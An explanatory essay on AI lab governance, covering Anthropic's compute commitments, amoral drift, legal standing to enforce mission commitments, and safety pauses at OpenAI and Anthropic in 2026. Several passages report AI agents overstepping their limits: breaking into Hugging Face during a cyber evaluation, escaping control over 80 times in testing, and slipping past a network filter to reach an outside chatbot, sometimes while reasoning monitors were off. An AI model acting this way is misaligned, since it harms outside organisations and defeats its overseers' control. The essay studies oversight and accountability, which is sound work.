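Press estimates of Anthropic's commitments nearly doubled in about two months, partly because it signed more contracts and partly because reporters counted different things. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* count of around $450 billion. A Reuters report published by CNA found $518 billion in a confidential draft of the prospectus. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, cite a *New York Times* tally of up to $807 billion. MarketWatch reached the same figure, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing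 Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that it does not measure fixed liabilities.

Anthropic left its own total blank in the October filing, then gave two figures in November. National Law Review reports the first as $895.4 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives the second as $900.9 billion, and press reports after the listing also attribute that figure to the prospectus.

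| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $450bn | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years |
| $518bn | Minimum expected spending with six partners over a decade |
| Up to $807bn | Contracts in the October filing, including spending that may never happen |
| $895.4bn | Purchase commitments and leases in the filing of 2 November |
| $900.9bn | The same categories in the filing of 10 November |

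The last figure is the best guide to what Anthropic owes under its contracts, and nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed dollar amount, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

Some of the $900.9 billion is uncertain. Of the slightly smaller total of 2 November, $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). For example, a contract with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion allows termination on 90 days' notice from March 2027.

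The largest commitments are much firmer. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If it uses less computing than that, it must pay the difference.

### What a pause would cost

When a company with fixed computing bills withdraws a product, it loses the revenue and still has to pay those bills, whereas a company that pays only for the computing it uses saves money.

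Anthropic earned about $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, spent 58% of that on computing and infrastructure, and had an operating loss of $567 million. Suppose it had withdrawn its best model for safety reasons and lost a quarter of its revenue, or $4.2 billion. If its computing costs had fallen in proportion, the operating loss would have grown to about $2.3 billion. If those costs had stayed fixed, the loss would have been about $4.8 billion.

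Revenue can also fall much faster than computing costs. Usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Observer reports, and many customers can reduce their spending at any time. But Anthropic has to order computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If a board decides to slow down in 2027, the company will therefore still have to pay for capacity it ordered based on earlier growth forecasts.

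Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year after delivery, about one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Because Anthropic has planned for growth, a long enough pause could cause difficulties even if revenue stayed flat.

One financing agreement makes slow growth even more expensive. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, which would add $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full $42 billion. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, at the expense of the other stockholders.

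The cost of a pause depends on what the company pauses. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it could use some of its training chips to serve customers. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026, and demand exceeded its capacity. In the third quarter, it ran short and bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices. A few months without training could therefore increase its profits. It would lose money later if rivals released better models and customers moved to them.

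This makes a long slowdown by one company especially costly. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus shows that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

Anthropic also has an unusually large amount of cash. At the end of September it had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to IBTimes UK. Its share of the listing proceeds was about $79 billion, and it had arranged to sell $26 billion of stock privately to business partners. If the private sale went through as planned, these sums total about $237 billion before fees.

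Anthropic's commitments come to $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If it had no revenue and the payments after the first year were spread evenly, its cash would cover them until about early 2029. This estimate excludes wages and other costs, but Anthropic would almost certainly continue to earn revenue.

The three-month delay in the earlier example, which cost $2 billion, would use less than 1% of this money. The computing contracts therefore don't force Anthropic's directors to launch any particular model. The contracts would matter far more if the company fell behind its rivals for a year or two. Directors who expect to fall behind might refuse a short delay because they think the cash will be more useful later.

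An ordinary startup has smaller bills but, like Trados, often has far less cash to see it through a delay.

### Amoral drift

Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita wrote about OpenAI and Anthropic in the *Harvard Business Review* soon after Altman's return. He argued that profit motives tend to weaken structures meant to restrain them, a process he called "amoral drift". The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term in 2017 to explain how a company can lose its social aims in a takeover, even if most of its stockholders share them.

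Suppose a careful AI company's shares are worth $100 each. A buyer could make them worth $120 by cutting safety work, and offers $110. Every stockholder would give up $15 a share to keep the company careful, so they would reject the offer if they voted on it together. But each decides separately whether to sell, and one small holder's choice hardly affects the result. Each therefore takes the extra $10, and the buyer gets the company.

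A body that elects the board without owning stock, such as Anthropic's trust, prevents a buyer from gaining control by purchasing shares. In 2023, however, Microsoft could get around the nonprofit's control of OpenAI by offering jobs to the staff instead of buying shares. Each employee faced a choice similar to that of the stockholders in the example, because one person who stayed at OpenAI out of loyalty to the mission could not have saved the nonprofit's control.

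A lab can also drift from its mission without a crisis. Investors can ask for a concession in each funding round, and managers can sign computing contracts that assume fast growth. Each decision may be sensible by itself. If directors refused one, the loss would be immediate and visible, while the benefit to the mission would be uncertain and might take years to appear. Replacing the directors doesn't solve this problem, because new ones would face the same choices.

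A company can drift from its original aims in this way without anyone acting in bad faith. This also happens to ordinary startups whose founders care about something other than profit, as craigslist's did, although a startup with only commercial aims has little to drift away from.

One reply is that safety can be profitable. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, told Observer that responsible development is commercially valuable because companies need AI systems they can trust for important decisions. This is convincing when an unsafe model would harm the customer who pays for it, but less so when it would harm outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack, because the customer may not pay more to protect them.

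Employees can also resist commercial pressure. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". TIME reported that he joined Anthropic within weeks. A developer that neglects safety may lose researchers it finds hard to replace. But if the most cautious people leave, the remaining staff may be less likely to object next time.

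The theory is also hard to test, because almost any change at a growing company can look like drift. OpenAI's removal of its profit cap fits the theory well, but Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board does not, because he has publicly criticized OpenAI.

OpenAI's restructuring is probably the best evidence that drift can stop. The company had strong financial reasons to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that plan after talks with the two attorneys general, who had legal authority over the charity and no money invested in the company. Anthropic's trust agreement does not name a similar outsider to enforce it.

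## Who can enforce a mission commitment

To enforce a promise in court, a person needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they exist to benefit humanity, but an ordinary member of the public has no standing to hold either company to its mission. Stockholders can sue over some commitments and a state attorney general over others, but nobody can sue over the rest.

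| Commitment | Who can sue | What they must show | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary directors' duties | Stockholders, usually on the company's behalf | Disloyalty, bad faith or gross negligence | Damages paid to the company, or a halt to a transaction |
| A PBC's duty to balance interests | Stockholders above a threshold | A decision that was uninformed, conflicted or beyond any sound judgment | A halt to the decision; damages in rare cases |
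| A nonprofit's charitable purpose | State attorney general | That directors neglected or betrayed the purpose | New directors, the return of assets, or a change in conduct |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreements | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | A breach of a specific term | Compliance with that term |
| Anthropic's trust agreement | Anthropic and some of its stockholders | That trustees failed in their duties | Compliance, or new trustees |
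| A safety framework under California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | That the company broke its own published framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| The White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody | | |

### Lawsuits by stockholders

A stockholder who thinks directors have harmed an ordinary company usually brings a derivative suit, pursuing the company's claim on its behalf. Any damages go to the company. Because the board normally decides whether the company sues, the stockholder must first ask the directors to act or show that at least half of them couldn't consider the request impartially. Many suits fail at that stage.

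Stockholders can bring a derivative suit over safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Stockholders of an AI developer could make a similar claim if its models broke into other companies' systems and its board had never arranged to hear about such incidents. But they would have to show bad faith, so directors who receive regular safety reports and misjudge the danger will usually win.

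Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can bring these claims too. To claim that the board failed to balance its three interests, they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares (section 367 of the Delaware Code). At a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%, which it is for any company worth more than $100 million.

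| A PBC worth $1 trillion | Smallest stake that can sue over balancing | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Private | $20 billion | 2% |
| Listed | $2 million | 0.0002% |

Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that OpenAI's latest funding round values it at $1.25 trillion, so shareholders would now need $25 billion of shares to sue over its balancing duty. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation own that much, and a few other investors might. Listing the company would lower the threshold by a factor of 10,000, and thousands of people could then sue.

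Anthropic has already passed that threshold. At its offer price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. A charity worried about AI safety could easily afford that stake and sue if it thought Anthropic gave the public too little weight, but so could a hedge fund that thought Anthropic gave the public too much. The statute covers both complaints, and investors with money at risk are more likely to pay for a lawsuit.

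The threshold for suing depends on how many shares a stockholder owns, regardless of voting rights. Amazon could therefore sue Anthropic's directors even though it cannot vote for them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace directors who neglect the mission, but it probably could not sue them for failing to balance the mission with other interests, because its single Class T share is a tiny fraction of the company's stock and has no economic value. The Foundation can both replace and sue OpenAI Group's directors.

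Stockholders with standing would still need evidence of what the board knew, because the law protects informed, disinterested directors. Under section 220 of the Delaware Code, a stockholder with a proper purpose can inspect minutes and other formal board records. If the minutes of a meeting about a launch covered revenue but not the people the model might harm, the stockholder would have a plausible case.

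Anthropic's listing gave its investors a separate claim under federal securities law if the prospectus misstated something important. That claim could help investors whom Anthropic misled about its safety work, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to do the work.

Stockholders of xAI's parent, SpaceX, may have less access to the courts. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and since 2025 Texas has let listed companies block derivative suits by holders of less than 3% of their shares. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion.

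### How a company can drop its public benefit status

A company's owners can also remove the duty by voting to convert a Delaware public benefit corporation into an ordinary corporation, if the board proposes the change. Until 2020, this required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock. Delaware then repealed that requirement, so a simple majority is now enough unless the charter requires more.

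Suppose a founder holds 40% of a PBC's votes and investors hold 60%. Before a 2020 reform, the founder could have blocked the investors from ending the company's PBC status. Now the investors can end it if the board proposes it, so the status does little to bind them. The reform also made it just as easy for an ordinary company to become a PBC, and some companies may be more willing to do so if they know they can reverse the decision.

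xAI shows how quietly this can happen. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the form. It gave up that status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, and the change became widely known only when news organisations reported it in August 2025. Delaware's voting rule didn't apply, but xAI also had no mission guardian whose consent it needed. Once the status was gone, so was any claim that the directors had to weigh the public's interests in later decisions.

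It would be harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to do the same. OpenAI Group can't change its mission without getting the Foundation's approval and notifying California. At Anthropic, a board with a majority elected by the trust would have to propose the change. If the vote counted as a general matter, the founders could then approve or block it with their special share. In both companies, the people who control the vote and the board protect the mission, and PBC law adds little.

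### What an attorney general can do

When a nonprofit neglects its purpose, the state attorney general can ask a court to replace its directors, recover charitable assets or order it to change its conduct.

The attorneys general can use this power over OpenAI's business through the Foundation. According to Not For Private Gain, they could intervene if the Foundation's directors appointed, or failed to remove, company directors who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee let a dangerous model launch for commercial reasons. Under OpenAI's original restructuring plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control, only stockholders could have sued if the company had grossly disregarded its mission.

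The attorney general would still have to prove that the Foundation's directors failed in their duty, which is difficult because the mission is vague. A director could defend almost any launch as a benefit to humanity. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from an earlier version of the mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar quoted by Fortune (2026), argues that because the mission doesn't mention safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The 2025 agreements partly solve this problem with specific terms, such as the requirement to ignore stockholders' financial interests when making safety decisions. An attorney general can prove a breach of one of those terms more easily than a failure to benefit humanity.

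Nobody can force an attorney general to act. Most state attorneys general are elected officials with limited staff, and the companies they supervise may be important to their state's finances. In California, AI-related companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI despite that, but another attorney general might not.

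No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general can supervise its mission in this way. The trust can presumably enforce its contractual rights against Anthropic, such as its right to information. But if the trustees became careless about safety, the public would have to rely on the company and its stockholders to enforce the trust agreement.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Donors usually cannot sue over how a charity uses their money unless they attached enforceable conditions to the gift. Musk's lawsuit tested whether a donor who was also a co-founder had a stronger right to sue. He had given OpenAI $38 million before he left its board in 2018, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

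Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by building a for-profit company on top of the nonprofit, and that Microsoft had helped them. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

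To win, Musk had to show that OpenAI had made a binding promise about how it would use his money, that it had broken the promise, and that he had sued in time. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers replied that the company had never agreed to remain purely a nonprofit and needed a commercial structure to pay for its research.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict of 18 May 2026 was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. The claim for breach of a charitable trust had a three-year limit and had to concern harm after August 2021. The unjust enrichment claim had a two-year limit, which made the date August 2022, and for the remaining claim the date was November 2021. The jury found that any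 harm had occurred before these dates. Musk said that he had understood the full change only in 2023, but OpenAI argued that he had been so close to the company that he should have known much sooner.

Nobody decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. xAI's separate appeal to the same court concerns trade secrets, not OpenAI's mission.

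The time limit for suing makes gradual change hard to challenge. OpenAI's structure changed in steps between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had to argue that a company still under the nonprofit's full control, with capped profits, had already betrayed the charity. By the time the donor had a stronger argument, the deadline could have passed. California's attorney general has much longer, because state law allows ten years for suits to enforce a charitable trust.

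Musk was also an awkward person to represent the public. In 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into Tesla, and he later founded a competitor. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt "to sabotage a competitor". If rivals can use lawsuits to disrupt a charity, the law has good reason to limit who can sue. But someone without Musk's money and commercial motive would probably have given up long before a trial.

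The lawsuit failed, but it forced OpenAI's leaders to testify under oath and produced most of what is publicly known about the Safety and Security Committee's delays to models. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review published a year after the restructuring, the lawsuit also showed that Altman held more than $2 billion of personal stakes in about nine companies that dealt with OpenAI. One deal was a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares. The House Oversight Committee has since opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

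### Has OpenAI kept its 2025 agreements?

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) published a point-by-point assessment of whether OpenAI had kept its 20 commitments to California and Delaware. The coalition's lawyers had opposed the restructuring, so they aren't neutral, but their verdicts are fairly cautious.

| Verdict | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation keeps its power over the board |
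| Presumed compliant | 8 | Leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions |
| Uncertain or still to be determined | 3 | OpenAI Group publishes an annual report on its mission |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means the coalition had seen no sign of a breach and had no way to check. The attorneys general can ask OpenAI's leaders directly, so they may know much more. *OpenAI Report Card* says Paul Christiano's appointment has since met one of the undecided commitments, but calls it the bare minimum.

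The most serious doubt concerns the mission-only rule. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the attack on Hugging Face in July was foreseeable. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that it did not have to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI has also acknowledged that monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved.

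These facts suggest poor judgment, but they don't prove that OpenAI broke the agreement. The mission-only rule applies to the company's directors and the Safety and Security Committee. If employees resumed the tests to keep a launch on schedule and no director knew, the company could have been reckless without any director putting profit before the mission. An attorney general would need to find out who made each decision, what they knew and why they made it. Not For Private Gain doesn't establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes.

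The coalition's second concern is that the Foundation appears to lack oversight staff, though OpenAI Group must provide them on reasonable request. If the Foundation never asked, its own directors may be at fault. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", although its committee can halt a model's release.

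The third potential breach concerns the board's independence. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so most of the board is clearly independent of management. The doubt is whether directors' outside business interests compromise their independence, and the company's board judges that for itself.

OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The company has since published technical reports, strengthened its safeguards and paused some work on its most capable models. These steps don't show whether the directors obeyed the mission-only rule before July. Only a court or a much fuller disclosure could establish that.

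### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It says OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

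Bonta makes two legal claims that could apply to any business. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California must show, for example, that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

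These claims may be easier to prove than a breach of the mission-only rule, because they don't depend on what directors were thinking. If OpenAI told the public that it monitored its tests but didn't, California doesn't have to show that anyone put profit before humanity.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be only $400,000, although a court could reach a far larger total by counting each customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but these could be hard to identify at a company that lost more than $20 billion last year. Because the Foundation is a charity, any money it had to pay would come from charitable funds.

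An injunction, a court order to change conduct, could therefore matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly or monitor every agent, and could punish it for disobeying. The Safety and Security Committee might be able to impose the same measures without a lawsuit, but its members can change their minds, and OpenAI's own boards choose them.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain points out, however, that OpenAI's incident was the only one known to involve extensive coordination between agents, and that staff had noticed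 early signs of it. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

### Rules for every developer

Bonta's choice of claims means that an AI developer can be sued over safety even without an unusual corporate structure. He said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. In January, he opened an investigation into sexual images made with xAI's Grok.

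California's AI safety law, SB 53, also applies regardless of a company's corporate form. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $1 million every 40 minutes, so the bad publicity from a violation might hurt it more than the fine.

The Midas Project, a watchdog, says OpenAI has already broken SB 53, California's AI safety law. The group claims that OpenAI promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and didn't (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In February, OpenAI disputed a similar complaint about an earlier model. The Midas Project can't bring a case under SB 53 itself, so it has to persuade the attorney general to bring one.

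Penalties for breaking a promise can also lead a company to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with SB 53, separate from its older and stricter Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain found that the new framework omits the older one's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger, and that it mostly covers models released to customers. The new framework also says OpenAI "may" seek outside input, while the older one commits it to working with third parties. The penalty for violating the SB 53 framework may not apply if OpenAI breaks a promise that appears only in the older one.

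Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement that developers undergo audits. Outside stockholders and officials often can't tell what a developer knew before an accident, and an auditor's records could help them find out. How much the records help will depend on who chooses the auditor and who can read the findings. An auditor whom the company can replace, and who reports only to its managers, would have little incentive to be blunt.

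The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has less legal force but gives company boards a direct role. Six technology companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for them. They also agreed to ensure that their AI tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company merely for ignoring it.

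OpenAI and Anthropic already had board safety committees. At Meta, a new committee could bring bad news to the board, but the founder would still control its members' seats.

The accord seems to have had some effect on audits. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI will give them access to source code, training data, unfinished models and staff, as each assessment requires. METR, for example, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said this work supports its commitments under the accord. But OpenAI was also under pressure because of the Hugging Face attack, so it might have hired assessors anyway.

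Voluntary promises can become partly enforceable once a company advertises them. If a developer falsely tells customers that independent auditors check its safeguards, a state can sue it for deception, as California has sued OpenAI over its earlier assurances. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces similar national rules, demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A company can avoid this risk by keeping its promises or making vaguer ones.

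Congress could also stop states from enforcing their own AI rules, as some members and candidates want. Reuters reports that Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules it thinks would unduly delay AI, is backing one such candidate and spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. Brockman and his wife gave the group $25 million, though OpenAI says they did so in a personal capacity, and they later cancelled a second $25 million donation. OpenAI itself has asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls. If Congress blocked state AI laws without replacing them, SB 53 and SB 315 could lose their force, and outsiders would have to rely more on general consumer law and on whoever controls each company's board.

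## What the structures have done in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have mission guardians, both delayed or restricted models in 2026, but so did Meta and Google, which have none. Those decisions alone therefore do not show that guardians make companies give up more for safety. No guardian is publicly known to have overruled managers who disagreed with it that year.

| Decision in 2026 | Who made it | Known part of the mission guardian | Cost to the company |
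|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause alone, February | Board | The policy called for consulting the trust | Credibility, not money |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February | Management | None known | A contract and a ban |
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview, April | Management | Trustees reportedly encouraged it | About two months of wider sales |
| Anthropic pauses some training environments, August | Management | None known | Several weeks of some training |
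| OpenAI slows its training, August | Management, as far as is known | Committee oversaw a related investigation | Two weeks of some training |
| OpenAI pauses again, September | Management, as far as is known | None known | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Management, as far as is known | None known | Perhaps a month without a new top model |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Management | No guardian | Undisclosed |
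| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon, September | Management | No guardian | Undisclosed |

### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its training. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, and the company could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

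The pause partly made up for missing preparation. In its framework, last updated in April 2025, OpenAI said it would add safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI classed Astra as critical before adding them, and that it worked out protections such as isolated test environments and restricted network access when it already needed them. Written standards would have given the Safety and Security Committee something to check that work against.

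The committee was overseeing the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but its role in the pause is unclear. It had formally requested delays to two earlier models, so it may have requested the pause too. Managers may instead have acted first.

OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in a training run slipped past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

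The delay was fairly short. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November. The delay still put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Mowshowitz considered it clearly the best model available until OpenAI could respond. Some customers probably switched to Claude.

An ordinary board might well have made the same choice. California was already investigating OpenAI, and if a new model had exceeded its instructions inside a customer's systems, the company could have lost far more than a month of sales. The decision is therefore weak evidence for the nonprofit structure, even if every director thought only about the mission.

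### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. The policy used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

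Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Whether that is right depends on how the others respond. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster with their next model. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the combined risk falls from about 2% to 1%. But if the pause sends money and customers to the rival, which then hurries and doubles its own risk to 2%, the combined risk stays about the same.

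The new condition also releases Anthropic from its pledge when the pledge would be most useful, which is when the company lacks a long lead and faces the strongest pressure to continue. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing and may not need a promise to make it do so.

Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for it propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's appointees did not yet have a majority on the board, and the trustees are not known to have objected. The trustees might have agreed with the change, since someone who cares only about humanity's long-term benefit could accept the argument about less careful rivals.

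Anthropic lost no revenue from the change, but it lost some trust. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts rate AI developers twice a year, quotes a reviewer who thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the labs' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. Only two of the four companies have mission guardians, so their structures made no visible difference on this issue.

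Anthropic could have made the pledge harder to drop by putting it in the charter, which the board could not change without a stockholder vote. Instead, it put the pledge in a policy that the board could rewrite. But a charter that forced the company to pause unilaterally would have frightened investors, and the directors could not have corrected it quickly if it turned out to be a mistake.

On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei promised that the company would pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure, the Hindustan Times reported. The promise resembles the old pledge but sets no threshold that would trigger a pause. Anthropic also has a strong reason to keep going. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company's main business plan is to have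 AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz writes that Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI development, which sets out what he wants from legislation and what Anthropic has already done without waiting for it. OpenAI has also agreed to admit outside evaluators, who could tell a board or the public when a company should slow down but can't make it do so.

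### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that it dropped the pledge, Anthropic refused the US defence department's demand for unrestricted use of its models, keeping its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract, and the department later banned the company, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

The contract was worth up to $200 million when the department announced it in 2025, slightly more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The ban was a larger risk because other government agencies and military suppliers might also have stopped buying from Anthropic. Anthropic's managers accepted that risk without knowing how far the government would go, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a lab putting its stated principles ahead of a customer.

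OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed it, but there has been no public answer so far. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI is committed to military work "without ideological constraints". OpenAI, which is controlled by a nonprofit, therefore ended up closer to founder-controlled xAI than to Anthropic, at least in its willingness to sign. Differences in the leaders' views seem to explain this better than differences in legal form.

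Anthropic's refusal also did not cover all military uses. The company had relaxed an earlier ban on them, and media reports say American forces used its technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. An interviewer later asked Amodei about a strike on an Iranian school that reportedly killed around 120 children. He didn't know whether the military had used Claude, but said this would not have broken Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. The index's reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements".

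The trustees are not known to have taken part in any of this. Anthropic created the trust for unusual, high-stakes questions such as a dispute with a government, so the trustees' silence could mean that they agreed with Amodei, advised him privately, or that nobody asked them.

### Mythos Preview and the training environments

Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit previously unreported software flaws. It identified thousands, across virtually every major operating system and browser, and some runs cost less than $50. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of trusted organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

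The *Financial Times* reported that the trustees encouraged the limited release. If so, it is the best example so far of the trust influencing a product. Morley and colleagues describe a right to advance notice, which would let the trustees comment while managers can still change their plans. But the managers may have already decided to limit the release before the trustees encouraged it. They also had commercial reasons for caution, since a wave of attacks on hospitals or banks would have brought lawsuits and probably new laws.

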